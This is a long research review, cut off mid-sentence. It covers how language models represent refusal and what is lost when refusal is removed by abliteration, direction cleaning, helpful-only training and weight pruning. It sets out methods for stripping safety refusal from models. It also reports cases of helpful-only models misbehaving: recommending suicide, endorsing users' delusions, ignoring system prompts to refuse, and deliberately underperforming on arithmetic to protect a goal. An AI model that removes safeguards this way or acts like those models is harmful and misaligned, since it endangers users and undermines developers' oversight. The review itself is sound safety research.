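Chat templates put a few fixed tokens between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the model's activity at the last token of the instruction with its activity at the last token of the whole prompt. The model's mistakes are useful for this comparison because the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Harmful requests that the model answered resembled other harmful requests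 at the end of the instruction, but resembled other answered requests at the end of the prompt.

Those patterns show at most that harmfulness and refusal can be read separately, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. Steering along a harmfulness direction taken from the end of the instruction made models refuse harmless requests, just as steering along the refusal direction does. To distinguish the two directions, they appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm and required the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The models normally answered "No" for harmless prompts. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally didn't.

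Only the harmfulness half of this test is convincing. A reader commenting on a forum summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as refusing to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words associated with refusal. If so, it would favour "No", which was already the expected answer, whether or not the model's judgement had changed. The harmfulness result is harder to explain this way, because a direction that only elicited refusal words should not have produced "Certainly". Asking the model to answer with neutral labels such as A and B would test both directions better.

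Attempts to reproduce the harmfulness result have had mixed success. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of such replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering initially flipped 23%, but it flipped none in a rerun that matched the steering strength and included a random-direction control. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) provides other evidence for the distinction. It reports that in a multilingual model, harmful and harmless prompts were most distinct in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal was largest in late layers and nearly perpendicular to the harm direction throughout. The near-perpendicular angle is weak evidence by itself, but the difference in depth adds to the case.

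If refusal and the judgement of harm are separate, a model can stop refusing a request and still represent it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found this in models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions, and with some jailbreaks, which suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal. A classifier built on Qwen2's harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model made for detecting unsafe content.

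Judging harm counts here as a competence and refusing as a disposition, so an edit that removes only refusal should leave the model as good at recognising harm as before. This has to be measured separately from refusal. Reblitz-Richardson measured a related skill, judging whether conduct is right or wrong. In OLMo-3-7B, ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero, while accuracy on these judgements barely changed, from 75% to 73%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of edit lowered accuracy from 75% to 60%, while random ablations left it at about 75%.

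Llama's refusals may draw on more of what the model uses for moral judgement than OLMo's do. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson copied activity between pairs of similar requests, restricting the copy to directions associated with moral content. In OLMo, the restricted copy reproduced 66% of the full copy's effect on judgement but only 24% of its effect on refusal. In Llama, the figures were 79% and 85%. The OLMo comparison used only 42 pairs, and the uncertainty interval for the gap includes zero, so this explanation is tentative. Llama's 15-point loss is better established, and a loss confined to moral judgement could easily go unnoticed in an MMLU average.

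## What models lose when refusal is removed

Arditi and colleagues reported little damage on standard benchmarks. Since then, people have abliterated models with other methods, and researchers have measured more of the effects.

### Benchmark scores

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compares three methods of removing refusal on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two make a single edit. The third searches many possible edits for one that reduces refusals while changing the start of the model's replies as little as possible. The table shows the change in each model's GSM8K score, in percentage points, with the change in MMLU in brackets.

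| Model | Edit found by search | First single edit | Second single edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | −4.47 (−0.49) | −0.99 (−0.39) | −0.23 (−0.01) |
| Mistral-7B | −0.15 (−0.28) | −0.91 (−0.76) | −0.23 (−0.32) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −18.81 (−1.56) | +1.51 (−0.69) | −0.38 (−0.03) |

Abliteration appears to damage arithmetic badly, but only occasionally. Yi went from solving 71% of GSM8K problems to 52%, a drop too large to be noise when the standard error of each score is about 1.3 points. Young concludes that mathematical reasoning is the ability most sensitive to abliteration, but this depends heavily on Yi's result. Only one other GSM8K change exceeds two points, and the remaining seven average −0.2.

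A larger study by the same author, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), covers 42 edited versions of ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Changes in each version's average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Only two of the 210 individual score changes were larger than eight points, and both were losses on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

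But these edits removed only part of the models' refusals. The original models refused 80% of harmful prompts on average, and the edited ones still refused 32%. In some models, a rescaling step inside each layer restored part of the deleted direction. When Young corrected one of the methods for this, refusals fell further in all four affected models. However, Gemma-4-31B lost 53 points on the programming test HumanEval and an average of 21 points across tests.

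This might suggest that thorough removal is always expensive, but Young also tested eight edited versions that other people had published. They refused only 6% of harmful prompts on average, and for two of the newer models they combined much lower refusal with small changes in capability. The damage seems to depend more on the edit than on how much refusal it removes. (Abliterated reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, generally did worse on hard mathematics and science questions in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025).)

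### Why arithmetic might suffer most

One of the two explanations Young's 2025 comparison offers for the GSM8K losses is that errors accumulate over a calculation. If a problem takes five steps and the model must get all of them right, solving 71% of such problems requires about 93% accuracy per step, and solving 52% requires about 88%. A loss of less than six points per step therefore lowers the score by 19 points.

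This is probably only part of the answer. The same edit lowered Yi's MMLU score by only 1.6 points. If each arithmetic step had become less reliable by that amount, the GSM8K score would have dropped by about 6 points. The comparison is rough, since an MMLU question isn't the same as a calculation step, but it leaves most of the actual GSM8K drop unexplained.

The other explanation is that refusal and mathematical reasoning share some circuitry. In that case, any edit that removed refusal from Yi should have harmed its arithmetic, but two of the three didn't. That result would rule out shared circuitry if all three edits had removed the same amount of refusal. But Young didn't match them on that, so the two that left arithmetic intact may have removed less.

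The test format may also matter. Of the three benchmarks in that comparison, only GSM8K required the model to write out a solution, and the scorer accepted only answers in the expected form. A model that found the right number but presented it differently would have lost the point. Counting wrong numbers separately from right numbers in the wrong format would show whether this happened.

The weakness may not be specific to mathematics. The worst losses in the larger study were on programming problems, which also require long answers that a small mistake can ruin.

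### Cleaning the direction

Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, argues that much of the damage comes from removing the wrong direction. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than whether the model refuses them. They also differ in grammar, in subject matter and in the skills they call on, and subtracting one average from the other picks up all of these differences. The raw direction is then a sum,

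r = s + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …,

where s is the refusal signal and each a is the direction of something else, such as logic, coding or imperative grammar. Removing r disturbs all of them.

Cristofano estimates the unwanted parts of the refusal direction r and subtracts them before the edit. For each skill or style worth protecting, a small set of contrasting prompts gives a direction in the usual way. A regression then finds the combination of these directions that best predicts r. Subtracting that combination from r leaves the cleaned direction, and the edit removes only that.

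The main measure of damage in this work is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the original model gives token t the probability p(t) of coming next, and the edited model gives it q(t), the divergence is

Σ q(t) log(q(t)/p(t)),

summed over all tokens. It is zero if the two models agree completely. Suppose the original model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%. If the edited model gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.044, using natural logarithms. To reach 2.088, the edited model would have to give about 97% to the token that used to have 10%.

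In Cristofano's tests on Qwen3-VL-4B, ablating the raw direction gave an average divergence of 2.088 on passages of ordinary text, and ablating the cleaned one gave 0.044. Both edits eliminated refusals on the test prompts. In four other models, cleaning reduced the divergence by factors of 5 to 84. The cleaned edits also removed refusals more reliably, leaving at most 2% of harmful prompts refused, while the raw edits left 42% in one model and 12% in another.

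It is less clear that cleaning accounts for all of the benefit. In one layer of the 2-billion-parameter model, the concept directions initially explained only about 3.5% of Cristofano's raw direction. Subtracting that part would leave a direction with a cosine of about 0.98 to the raw one. Such a small correction could still matter if the model's activity is very strong along the part it removes. But the method also adjusts the strength of the edit and repeats the whole procedure on prompts that the model still refuses. Isolating the benefit of cleaning would require applying these same steps to the raw direction.

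To check that skills survived, Cristofano used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. On average, a model with a perplexity of 6 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The largest increase on GSM8K texts was from 5.832 to 5.876. On programming texts, perplexity fell in all five models.

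Perplexity is weak evidence that the models can still do mathematics. It is measured by giving the model a correct solution and having it predict each next token, so the model's own mistakes never affect the next step. If arithmetic suffers because errors accumulate, perplexity will not reflect the decline.

Perplexity can also hide a loss of competence because it averages over all tokens. If a solution has 100 tokens, five of which are digits that determine the answer, and the original model gives each of those digits a probability of 0.9, it would get all five right 59% of the time. If the rise in perplexity from 5.832 to 5.876 came entirely from those five tokens, that rate would drop to 28%. A real loss would probably be spread over more tokens, but the perplexity score would be the same in both cases.

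The improvements are also suspicious. Perplexity fell in eight of the ten comparisons, and removing refusals shouldn't make a model better at programming. Perhaps the edited models' predictions moved closer to the style of the test texts. Cristofano also reports mathematics and programming perplexity only for the cleaned edits, so we can't tell whether the raw edits harmed those skills. Cristofano acknowledges that these proxies can't replace tests of what the models do.

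First-token divergence seems to be an especially poor guide to lost skill. Across 56 edited models, Young found a correlation of −0.03 between it and the change in benchmark scores. A measure computed over the original model's whole answer correlated more strongly, at −0.48. Low first-token divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its skills. Young had selected edits with little first-token divergence, though, so the result doesn't show that a higher value like 2.088 is harmless.

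A low KL divergence may not guarantee truthful answers either. In *What does abliteration actually cost*, an edited Qwen3.5-27B lost only 0.66 points on MMLU but 5.75 and 6.87 points on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. According to a summary of *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, abliteration made a model more likely to state popular falsehoods, and the usual KL check didn't detect the change. The summary also reports that a probe could still read the true answer from the model's activity. This makes a change of disposition a more likely cause than lost knowledge, although the model may no longer use what the probe reads.

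### Betting on shares

Most benchmarks have right answers, so they can't detect a change in how a model judges questions that nobody can reliably answer. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such a change by testing a Gemma model, a Qwen model and an abliterated version of each on the Warsaw stock market. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read the same analysts' briefs and debate transcript as the others, then bet on whether a share would rise or fall. The four models made 21,600 decisions, covering 60 shares over 18 weeks with five repetitions.

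The abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had registered the prediction that the abliterated models would be more optimistic before collecting the data. The original models never refused to make a decision, so the difference can't come from opinions that refusals had previously hidden.

The general rise in share prices during those weeks doesn't explain the difference, because both versions of each model were tested on the same market. The gap also persisted in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. None of the models could predict prices better than a coin toss, so the edit changed their inclinations on a task at which they had no skill.

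After refusal was removed, average stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Gemma's change is tiny but statistically distinguishable from zero, and the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. A registered prediction about very low confidence failed because the models almost never reported confidence that low. Fafuła hadn't predicted that confidence would move in opposite directions in the two models, so this result needs replication, but it counts against the idea that removing refusal makes every model more confident.

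Fafuła didn't test models with a random direction removed, so the added optimism may come from disturbing the weights rather than from losing refusal. The effect had the same sign in both model families, but this is only mild evidence against that explanation, because two random shifts would agree half the time. Both abliterated models also came from the same publisher, whose method isn't fully public, and the task used only one role and one language, Polish. Fafuła suggests that the models may have become more positive or agreeable in general, which a test unrelated to finance could check.

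The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła discarded the run and repeated it with the original template. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed in different ways and found that abliteration made a model less doubtful. With clean versions, however, the edited Gemma's stated confidence went down. Anyone who compares a downloaded abliterated model with its original risks measuring differences in chat templates or compression.

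### Willingness and skill in security work

If a model can do legitimate security work that it refuses, removing refusal should improve its performance. Isaac and Gervais tested this with 30 authorised defensive tasks, such as classifying vulnerabilities and repairing unsafe code, each scored from 0 to 1. Three small Qwen models averaged 0.46. Projecting out the refusal direction raised the average to 0.50, while projecting out a random direction or telling the models that the work was authorised raised it to 0.47.

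Training on examples of authorised security work raised the score to 0.87. It raised apparently unsafe compliance with requests outside the permitted scope only from 0.10 to 0.13, compared with 0.47 after removal of the refusal direction.

Removing refusals alone could not have achieved the same gain. The original models refused 17% of the security tasks. If those tasks scored zero, the models averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they attempted. Attempting every task at that standard would give an overall score of 0.55, and even perfect answers to the refused tasks would raise it to only 0.63. The rest of the increase to 0.87 has to come from better answers to tasks the models had already attempted.

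The 0.87 may overstate how much skill the models gained. The synthetic training examples came from the same kinds of task as the test, and the scorer applied fixed rules, so some of the gain may come from learning what a good answer should look like. When the researchers ran the code from four repair tasks, the original model and the one without the refusal direction each passed one, and the trained model passed two, but these are too few tasks to show how much skill the models gained. The unsafe-compliance figures are also imprecise because they come from only ten requests per model.

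When Isaac and Gervais removed a four-dimensional set of refusal directions instead of a single direction, the security score was 0.51 and unsafe compliance stayed at 0.10, so the large increase in unsafe compliance wasn't an inevitable result of projection either. These results don't make clear why removing more did less harm, and with so few test requests the difference could be partly luck.

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that removing refusal can also make a model more useful. The study asked Gemma-4-31B and a published abliterated version to repair 59 known vulnerabilities in Java programs, wording each request in three ways. The abliterated model produced a usable patch in 67.8% of the 177 attempts, compared with 29.9% for the original.

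Far fewer patches passed every test: six from the abliterated model and two from the original, or 5% and 4% of their usable patches. Most of the advantage in finished repairs therefore came from offering more patches. The results for different request wordings support this. The original model produced 32 usable patches when the request used neutral language, 13 when it stressed that the work was authorised and 8 when it used security terms. With neutral wording, the original model made two successful repairs and the abliterated model made one.

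Some of the abliterated model's advantage seems to come from better patches. Of its usable patches, 48% compiled, compared with 30% of the original's. But this advantage didn't extend to neutral requests in other languages. The original did better at every stage in C and C++, finishing with seven successful repairs against four, and was narrowly ahead in Python, with six against five. All of these counts are small. It seems safe to conclude only that abliteration helps when refusals prevent a model from using a skill it already has.

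### Models trained to be helpful only

Developers face the same problem when they test whether a model could help with something dangerous. If the model refuses, they don't learn whether it could have succeeded. Some therefore train "helpful-only" versions, which should comply with any request. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's testing of that model, describes these versions as lacking safeguards and other harmlessness training.

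The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows the purpose of helpful-only versions. Anthropic tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The released version refused. The helpful-only version was still well below the level needed to do so autonomously, so refusal wasn't the only obstacle. The system card for Mythos 5.1 also mentions a helpful-only version in the same kind of test.

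This method works only if the helpful-only version otherwise behaves like the released model, and it often doesn't. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only GPT-4o, used for internal evaluations, that recommended suicide to users who hadn't asked about it. The researchers think this was probably a side effect of the helpful-only training.

*Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* examines several helpful-only models, including three from Anthropic. Some showed emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training had made them behave badly in unrelated situations. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, and when it complied, it often expressed regret if the user later asked about it. Most of the models also went along with users who described delusions, as if they had learned not to question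 people as well as not to refuse them.

Most of them also kept answering harmful requests when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. The abliterated Llama-2, in contrast, went back to refusing many harmful requests under such a prompt. Training a model to comply with every user request can apparently make it less obedient to a developer who later wants it to refuse.

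Removing refusals doesn't inevitably cause these problems. The researchers saw many of the same faults in their own helpful-only models, which they had trained on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Training on the same amount of harmless data didn't cause severe misalignment, so the content of the examples mattered. Most of the faults became less severe when the researchers also trained the models on a written description of a helpful-only character, though the models still often supported delusions. In a comment on the post, someone who had run similar experiments reports that neutral, factual compliance with harmful requests caused much less misalignment than enthusiastic compliance.

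The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 simple arithmetic problems along with a goal that a high score would put at risk. The helpful-only version deliberately did badly much more often than the ordinary version, and in its written reasoning it put the goal ahead of accuracy. Developers who use a helpful-only model to test a system's capabilities therefore have to check that the model is trying.

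## Refusal in models that reason before answering

Most of the models in the ablation experiments so far start answering immediately, so whether they refuse has to be determined before the first word. A reasoning model first works through the request in a chain of thought, or trace, and then answers. Refusal could be determined before, during or just after the trace. The trace also becomes input for everything that follows, so both its text and the residual stream can carry a tendency to refuse, and editing one direction might not affect all of that tendency.

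### How much the trace settles

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi looked for the point at which four open-weight models decide whether to refuse. Three are distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a larger model's reasoning traces. Two of these, one built on a Llama model and one on a Qwen model, imitate DeepSeek-R1, and the other is Qwen3-8B. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, learned partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and its developer also trained it to reason about written safety policies.

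The main dataset contains 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. For this experiment the researchers added 500 borderline prompts because GPT-OSS refused so many of the original ones. Each model wrote five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace. GPT-OSS also judged every answer, including its own, on a scale from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance). The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores, first across all the answers to a prompt and then among answers that share a trace.

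| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of each drop would occur even if the trace made no difference, because a set of five answers tends to vary less than a set of 25. For a prompt that a model refuses one time in twenty, this effect alone would nearly halve the average. The figures for the first three models are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

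Results on individual prompts are more convincing. For some prompts, answers from the same trace almost always agreed, while different traces led to opposite outcomes. If the trace made no difference, and every answer were either a clear refusal or full compliance, fewer than one prompt in a million would meet the study's criteria for this pattern. DeepSeek Llama-8B and GPT-OSS each had at least 32 such prompts. The outcome on these prompts can't have been fixed before the reasoning began, because a model processes an identical prompt the same way each time, and only the randomly sampled words differ.

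A prompt that a model always refuses is less informative, because the model may have settled on refusal before the trace, or every trace may lead to refusal. Work on other decisions has found both patterns. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether reasoning models would call an external tool, in some cases before the models had written any reasoning. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe for a model's decision to intervene did little better than a prediction from the text until near the end of the trace, when the probe's AUROC rose to 0.976.

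### When one sentence is enough

To find where in the trace the outcome becomes fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 of the prompts on which the trace mattered most. They kept the first sentence of a trace and let the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The variation among the ten results shows how unsettled the outcome still is at each point.

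In the distilled model DeepSeek Llama-8B, the variation often disappeared after a single sentence, while in GPT-OSS it shrank gradually over the whole trace. The models differ in size, safety training and how they learned to reason, so the experiment can't show which of these matters. The prompts were also deliberately unusual, so the result may not hold for typical requests.

Very similar opening sentences could lead to very different scores. For one request about a financial crime, an opening that described someone asking the question led to an average score of 0.00 over 15 completions in the Llama model. An opening in which the model began working out how a person might do it led to 0.98. The same two openings led to 0.13 and 1.00 in DeepSeek Qwen-7B, perhaps because both models had imitated the same teacher. The pattern isn't strict, since an opening about how to teach someone the same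 thing led to only 0.18 in the Llama model and 0.58 in the Qwen model.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, got a similar result with even less text. Forcing the same two DeepSeek models to begin their traces with one safety-related token cut harmful answers from 37% to 4% in the Llama model and from 49% to 20% in the Qwen model. Opening with a longer safety phrase lowered the Llama model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 75.2 to 67.4, but raised Qwen3-8B's from 79.6 to 82.4. Whether adding caution reduces competence seems to depend on the model.

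### Text and activity together

If the trace can determine the outcome, an edit to the model's activity may work mainly by changing what the model writes. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two effects in DeepSeek Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal under several conditions:

- With the original trace held fixed, it complied with 39% of the requests.
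- With no trace at all, it complied with 70%.
- When it wrote a new trace under steering, it complied with 94%.
- When the researchers kept that new trace but switched the steering off, it complied with 48%.

So the original traces supported refusal even while steering opposed it, and the new traces supported compliance without any steering. Neither the text nor the activity accounts for the whole effect. The evidence comes from a single model, which always refused these requests, so their original traces were bound to favour refusal.

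On a broader set of requests, reasoning can make harmful responses more common. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Switching it on increased the rate of harmful responses in all four, from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-parameter model, although each model's weights stayed the same.

It is unclear at what point refusal weakens in such cases. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that the refusal signal in DeepSeek's distilled models dropped at the first token of the trace. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, studied some of the same models and found that the signal stayed high during the trace and dropped at the last few tokens before the answer. The studies may disagree because they measured refusal differently. Yang, Yu and colleagues used directions from related chat models, while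 Yin and colleagues trained a probe on the final tokens of finished examples, and either measure may be unreliable at other positions. Interventions at both points reduced harmful answers, so it may be possible to influence refusal at both.

### Ablation in reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried removing refusal directions from their four models. They computed one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from all the tokens of the trace. The cosine similarity between the two was generally low, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal.

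Ablating the trace direction cut GPT-OSS's refusal rate from 93% to 3.5% on 487 prompts not used to find the directions. The other three models refused between 0.4% and 7.5% of these prompts after the same ablation. Ablation was less reliable on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, with average compliance scores ranging from 0.50 to 0.89 for the trace direction and from 0.29 to 0.82 for the prompt direction.

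Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation is less reliable in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. This is plausible, but the earlier experiments on chat models used different prompts and often a more lenient test that looked for stock refusal phrases. When Yang, Meier and colleagues checked such a test against human labels for DeepSeek Llama-8B, it detected only 36% of the refusals. Ablation would probably have looked more successful in reasoning models if Yamaguchi and colleagues had used such a test.

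Some of the failures were unfinished outputs, not refusals. After the researchers removed the prompt direction, GPT-OSS failed to finish 40% of its outputs on the 24 prompts, up from 2.4%. Some traces looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. The researchers scored unfinished outputs as zero, which lowered the average to 0.56. Finished outputs averaged about 0.94.

To measure competence, they removed the trace direction and ran three hard benchmarks: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (a selection of the GPQA science questions), and BBEH Mini (varied reasoning tasks). Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5 to 30% in relative terms. For example, a drop from 40% correct to 32% would be a relative loss of 20%.

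The individual figures are noisy. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a drop from twelve correct answers to ten is a 17% relative loss. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs on it can lead to different conclusions. But if rises and falls were equally likely and the comparisons were independent, at least ten of the twelve comparisons would show a fall only about 2% of the time. The losses also look more consistent than those Young found in chat models, though Young used different benchmarks, which may explain some of the difference.

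### Why reasoning might suffer

One explanation is that refusal and reasoning depend on some of the same parts of the model. The best evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, who found neurons that were especially active when models refused and set their activity to zero. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 18%, compared with 7% when they did the same to an equal number of random neurons. However, they had chosen the refusal neurons for large differences in activity, so zeroing them may have disturbed the model more. Random neurons with similar typical activity would have made a fairer comparison.

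Other results suggest that any overlap between reasoning and refusal is limited. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, compared a direction for correct reasoning with one for refusal in two small Qwen2.5 models. The cosine similarity averaged about 0.13 in magnitude and was negative through the middle and later layers, where the directions pointed slightly away from each other. Fine-tuning these models on harmless reasoning examples roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers, but this pattern didn't appear in a larger Qwen model or in the Gemma and Ministral models they tested. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that removing neurons associated with reasoning made two distilled DeepSeek models safer, while removing random neurons didn't. If refusal depended on those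 neurons, removing them should have weakened it. Reasoning may instead suppress refusal, in which case the two interact without relying on the same parts.

The extracted direction could also be impure, as Cristofano argues for chat models. This seems especially likely for a direction averaged over whole traces. A trace that ends in refusal tends to contain reasons why the request is unacceptable, while one that ends in compliance contains work on the task. The difference between them may therefore include a signal for working through a problem, which is also necessary for mathematics.

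Results from a much larger reasoning model fit this explanation. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tried to stop an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model from refusing questions about Chinese politics. Their best method cut refusals from 92% to 24% and barely changed the GSM8K score, from 96.7 to 96.1, though the score on an engineering test fell from 76.9 to 67.7. Another way of estimating the direction from the same prompts cut refusals only to 67% but lowered the GSM8K score to 90.9. If removing refusal itself harmed arithmetic, the first method should have lowered the GSM8K score more. The two methods also used different layers and strengths, so the purity of the direction isn't the only possible cause of the difference.

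The remaining explanation is that long reasoning may amplify any small disturbance, even one unrelated to refusal. If an edit added a 0.2% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, about 18% of hundred-step solutions would fail because of these mistakes. Real models can notice and correct errors, so the true effect could be smaller.

Rounding errors are a natural test because they disturb a model without targeting any behaviour. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that these errors can change which token a model picks when the top candidates are nearly tied. In *Lost in Rounding* (2026), coarser rounding of part of the internal state made five of six models reason for longer. Accuracy fell significantly in two models, and nearly all the lost answers had hit the length limit. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*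 (2026) examined models with weights stored at lower precision and found that in up to 52% of failures, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that such compression does more damage on harder tasks.

But longer outputs don't always amplify a disturbance. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), rounding differences changed about the same share of outputs when the average solution grew from 170 tokens to between 438 and 606. Even the longer solutions are short for a reasoning model. In *TrustMI* (2026), steering a Qwen model lowered its score on harmless tasks by 14.6 points with reasoning off and by only 5.0 with it on. The model could reason undisturbed because the steering didn't act on its reasoning trace, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues applied their edit at every token.

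### A control that could tell them apart

Yamaguchi and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, and simply ablating one wouldn't be enough. A model usually has little activity along a random direction, so setting that activity to zero changes very little. A fairer control would subtract a vector of the same length as the one ablation removes, but pointing elsewhere. With r as the refusal direction and u as a random direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, the edit is

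h' = h − u(r·h).

At each point where it is applied, this disturbs the residual stream as much as the real edit does but leaves the activity along r in place. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) used a similar design for another question. It steered a distilled Qwen model during its reasoning along a learned direction, a random one of matched strength, and a perpendicular one.

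If the matched random edits lowered the benchmark scores as much as ablation did, amplification would be the best explanation. The case for it would be stronger if the scores fell less when the same model answered without a trace, which Qwen3-8B can do. Later layers may ignore random directions, though, so the experiment should also include a learned direction unrelated to refusal, such as one for formal style.

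If these controls did little harm, the next step would be to remove a cleaned refusal direction. If this suppressed refusals just as well and the benchmark scores recovered, impurity in the original direction would be the likely cause of the losses. If the losses remained however carefully researchers cleaned the direction, shared machinery would become the most plausible explanation. The causes could also combine, since an impure direction might introduce small errors that grow over a long reasoning trace.

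## Whether safety training occupies its own part of the weights

All the edits so far target a direction in the model's activity, even when someone builds them into the weights, whereas training changes the weights directly. If safety training changed only a part of the weights that nothing else used, developers could protect that part during later training, and anyone who found it could delete it. The results of two well-known studies seem to conflict on whether such a part exists.

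### Deleting refusals weight by weight

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. They scored each weight W as |W × ∂L/∂W|, where L is the model's error on a set of responses. The score estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 scores 0.1 if the error rises at a rate of 0.2 per unit of weight.

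One study scored every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. It then zeroed the weights that were in the top few per cent for refusal but not in the top few per cent for ordinary instructions.

Sparing the shared weights was essential. When the researchers deleted the weights with the highest refusal scores, including the shared ones, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. That is no better than guessing, which would score about 0.375 because three of the tests offer two options and three offer four.

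Wei and colleagues deleted 2.4% of all weights, sparing those that safety shares with general ability. Apparent compliance with harmful requests rose from zero to 92%, and accuracy was 0.51 afterwards. They describe utility as largely unaffected, which is generous, because the model lost about a third of its above-chance accuracy. They also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so some of the 92% may be nonsense from a damaged model.

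Their other method separated refusal from competence more cleanly. It treats each weight matrix as a sum of components, called ranks, each with one output direction. The researchers took the six components most important for refusal and removed the part of them that was perpendicular to the components most important for ordinary instructions. Compliance rose to 71% and accuracy stayed at 0.58. They found this setting by searching over many, so the result shows that a deletion can raise compliance without reducing accuracy, but it doesn't show that most deletions would.

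None of the six tests measures whether a model can recognise harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2024 weight-deletion method to newer models and also tested recognition of harm. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same six tests dropped only from 0.63 to 0.61, but the edited model labelled 63% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. The edited Qwen2.5-14B recognised only 18% of harmful requests, down from 99%. When asked why a request for pirated software was harmful, it objected that "pirate software" was ambiguous. An average over general benchmarks would hide this damage, as it would the loss of moral judgement after directional ablation.

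Orgad and colleagues also suppressed refusal by deleting a different set of weights, about 2,600 times smaller. So neither set is the only place where an edit can stop refusals. (They report that the two sets overlap by just 0.02%. If that is a share of the two sets combined, as in their other comparisons, the difference in size alone would keep it below 0.04%, so the smaller set could lie largely inside the bigger one.)

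Wei and colleagues froze the safety weights they had found, but this mostly didn't protect refusal from further training, which suggests that those weights don't contain all of it. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on 50 harmless examples raised compliance to 91%, whether or not they froze nearly half of the model's weights, starting with those most important for safety. Freezing two thirds lowered compliance only to 85%. With ten examples, freezing two thirds lowered it from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that training creates new routes around the original mechanism.

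### Tracking what later training changes

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, approached the question through training. They were testing an assumption behind several defences, which try to keep a model safe during fine-tuning by controlling how the weights move relative to a "safety subspace". A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and proceeded as follows:

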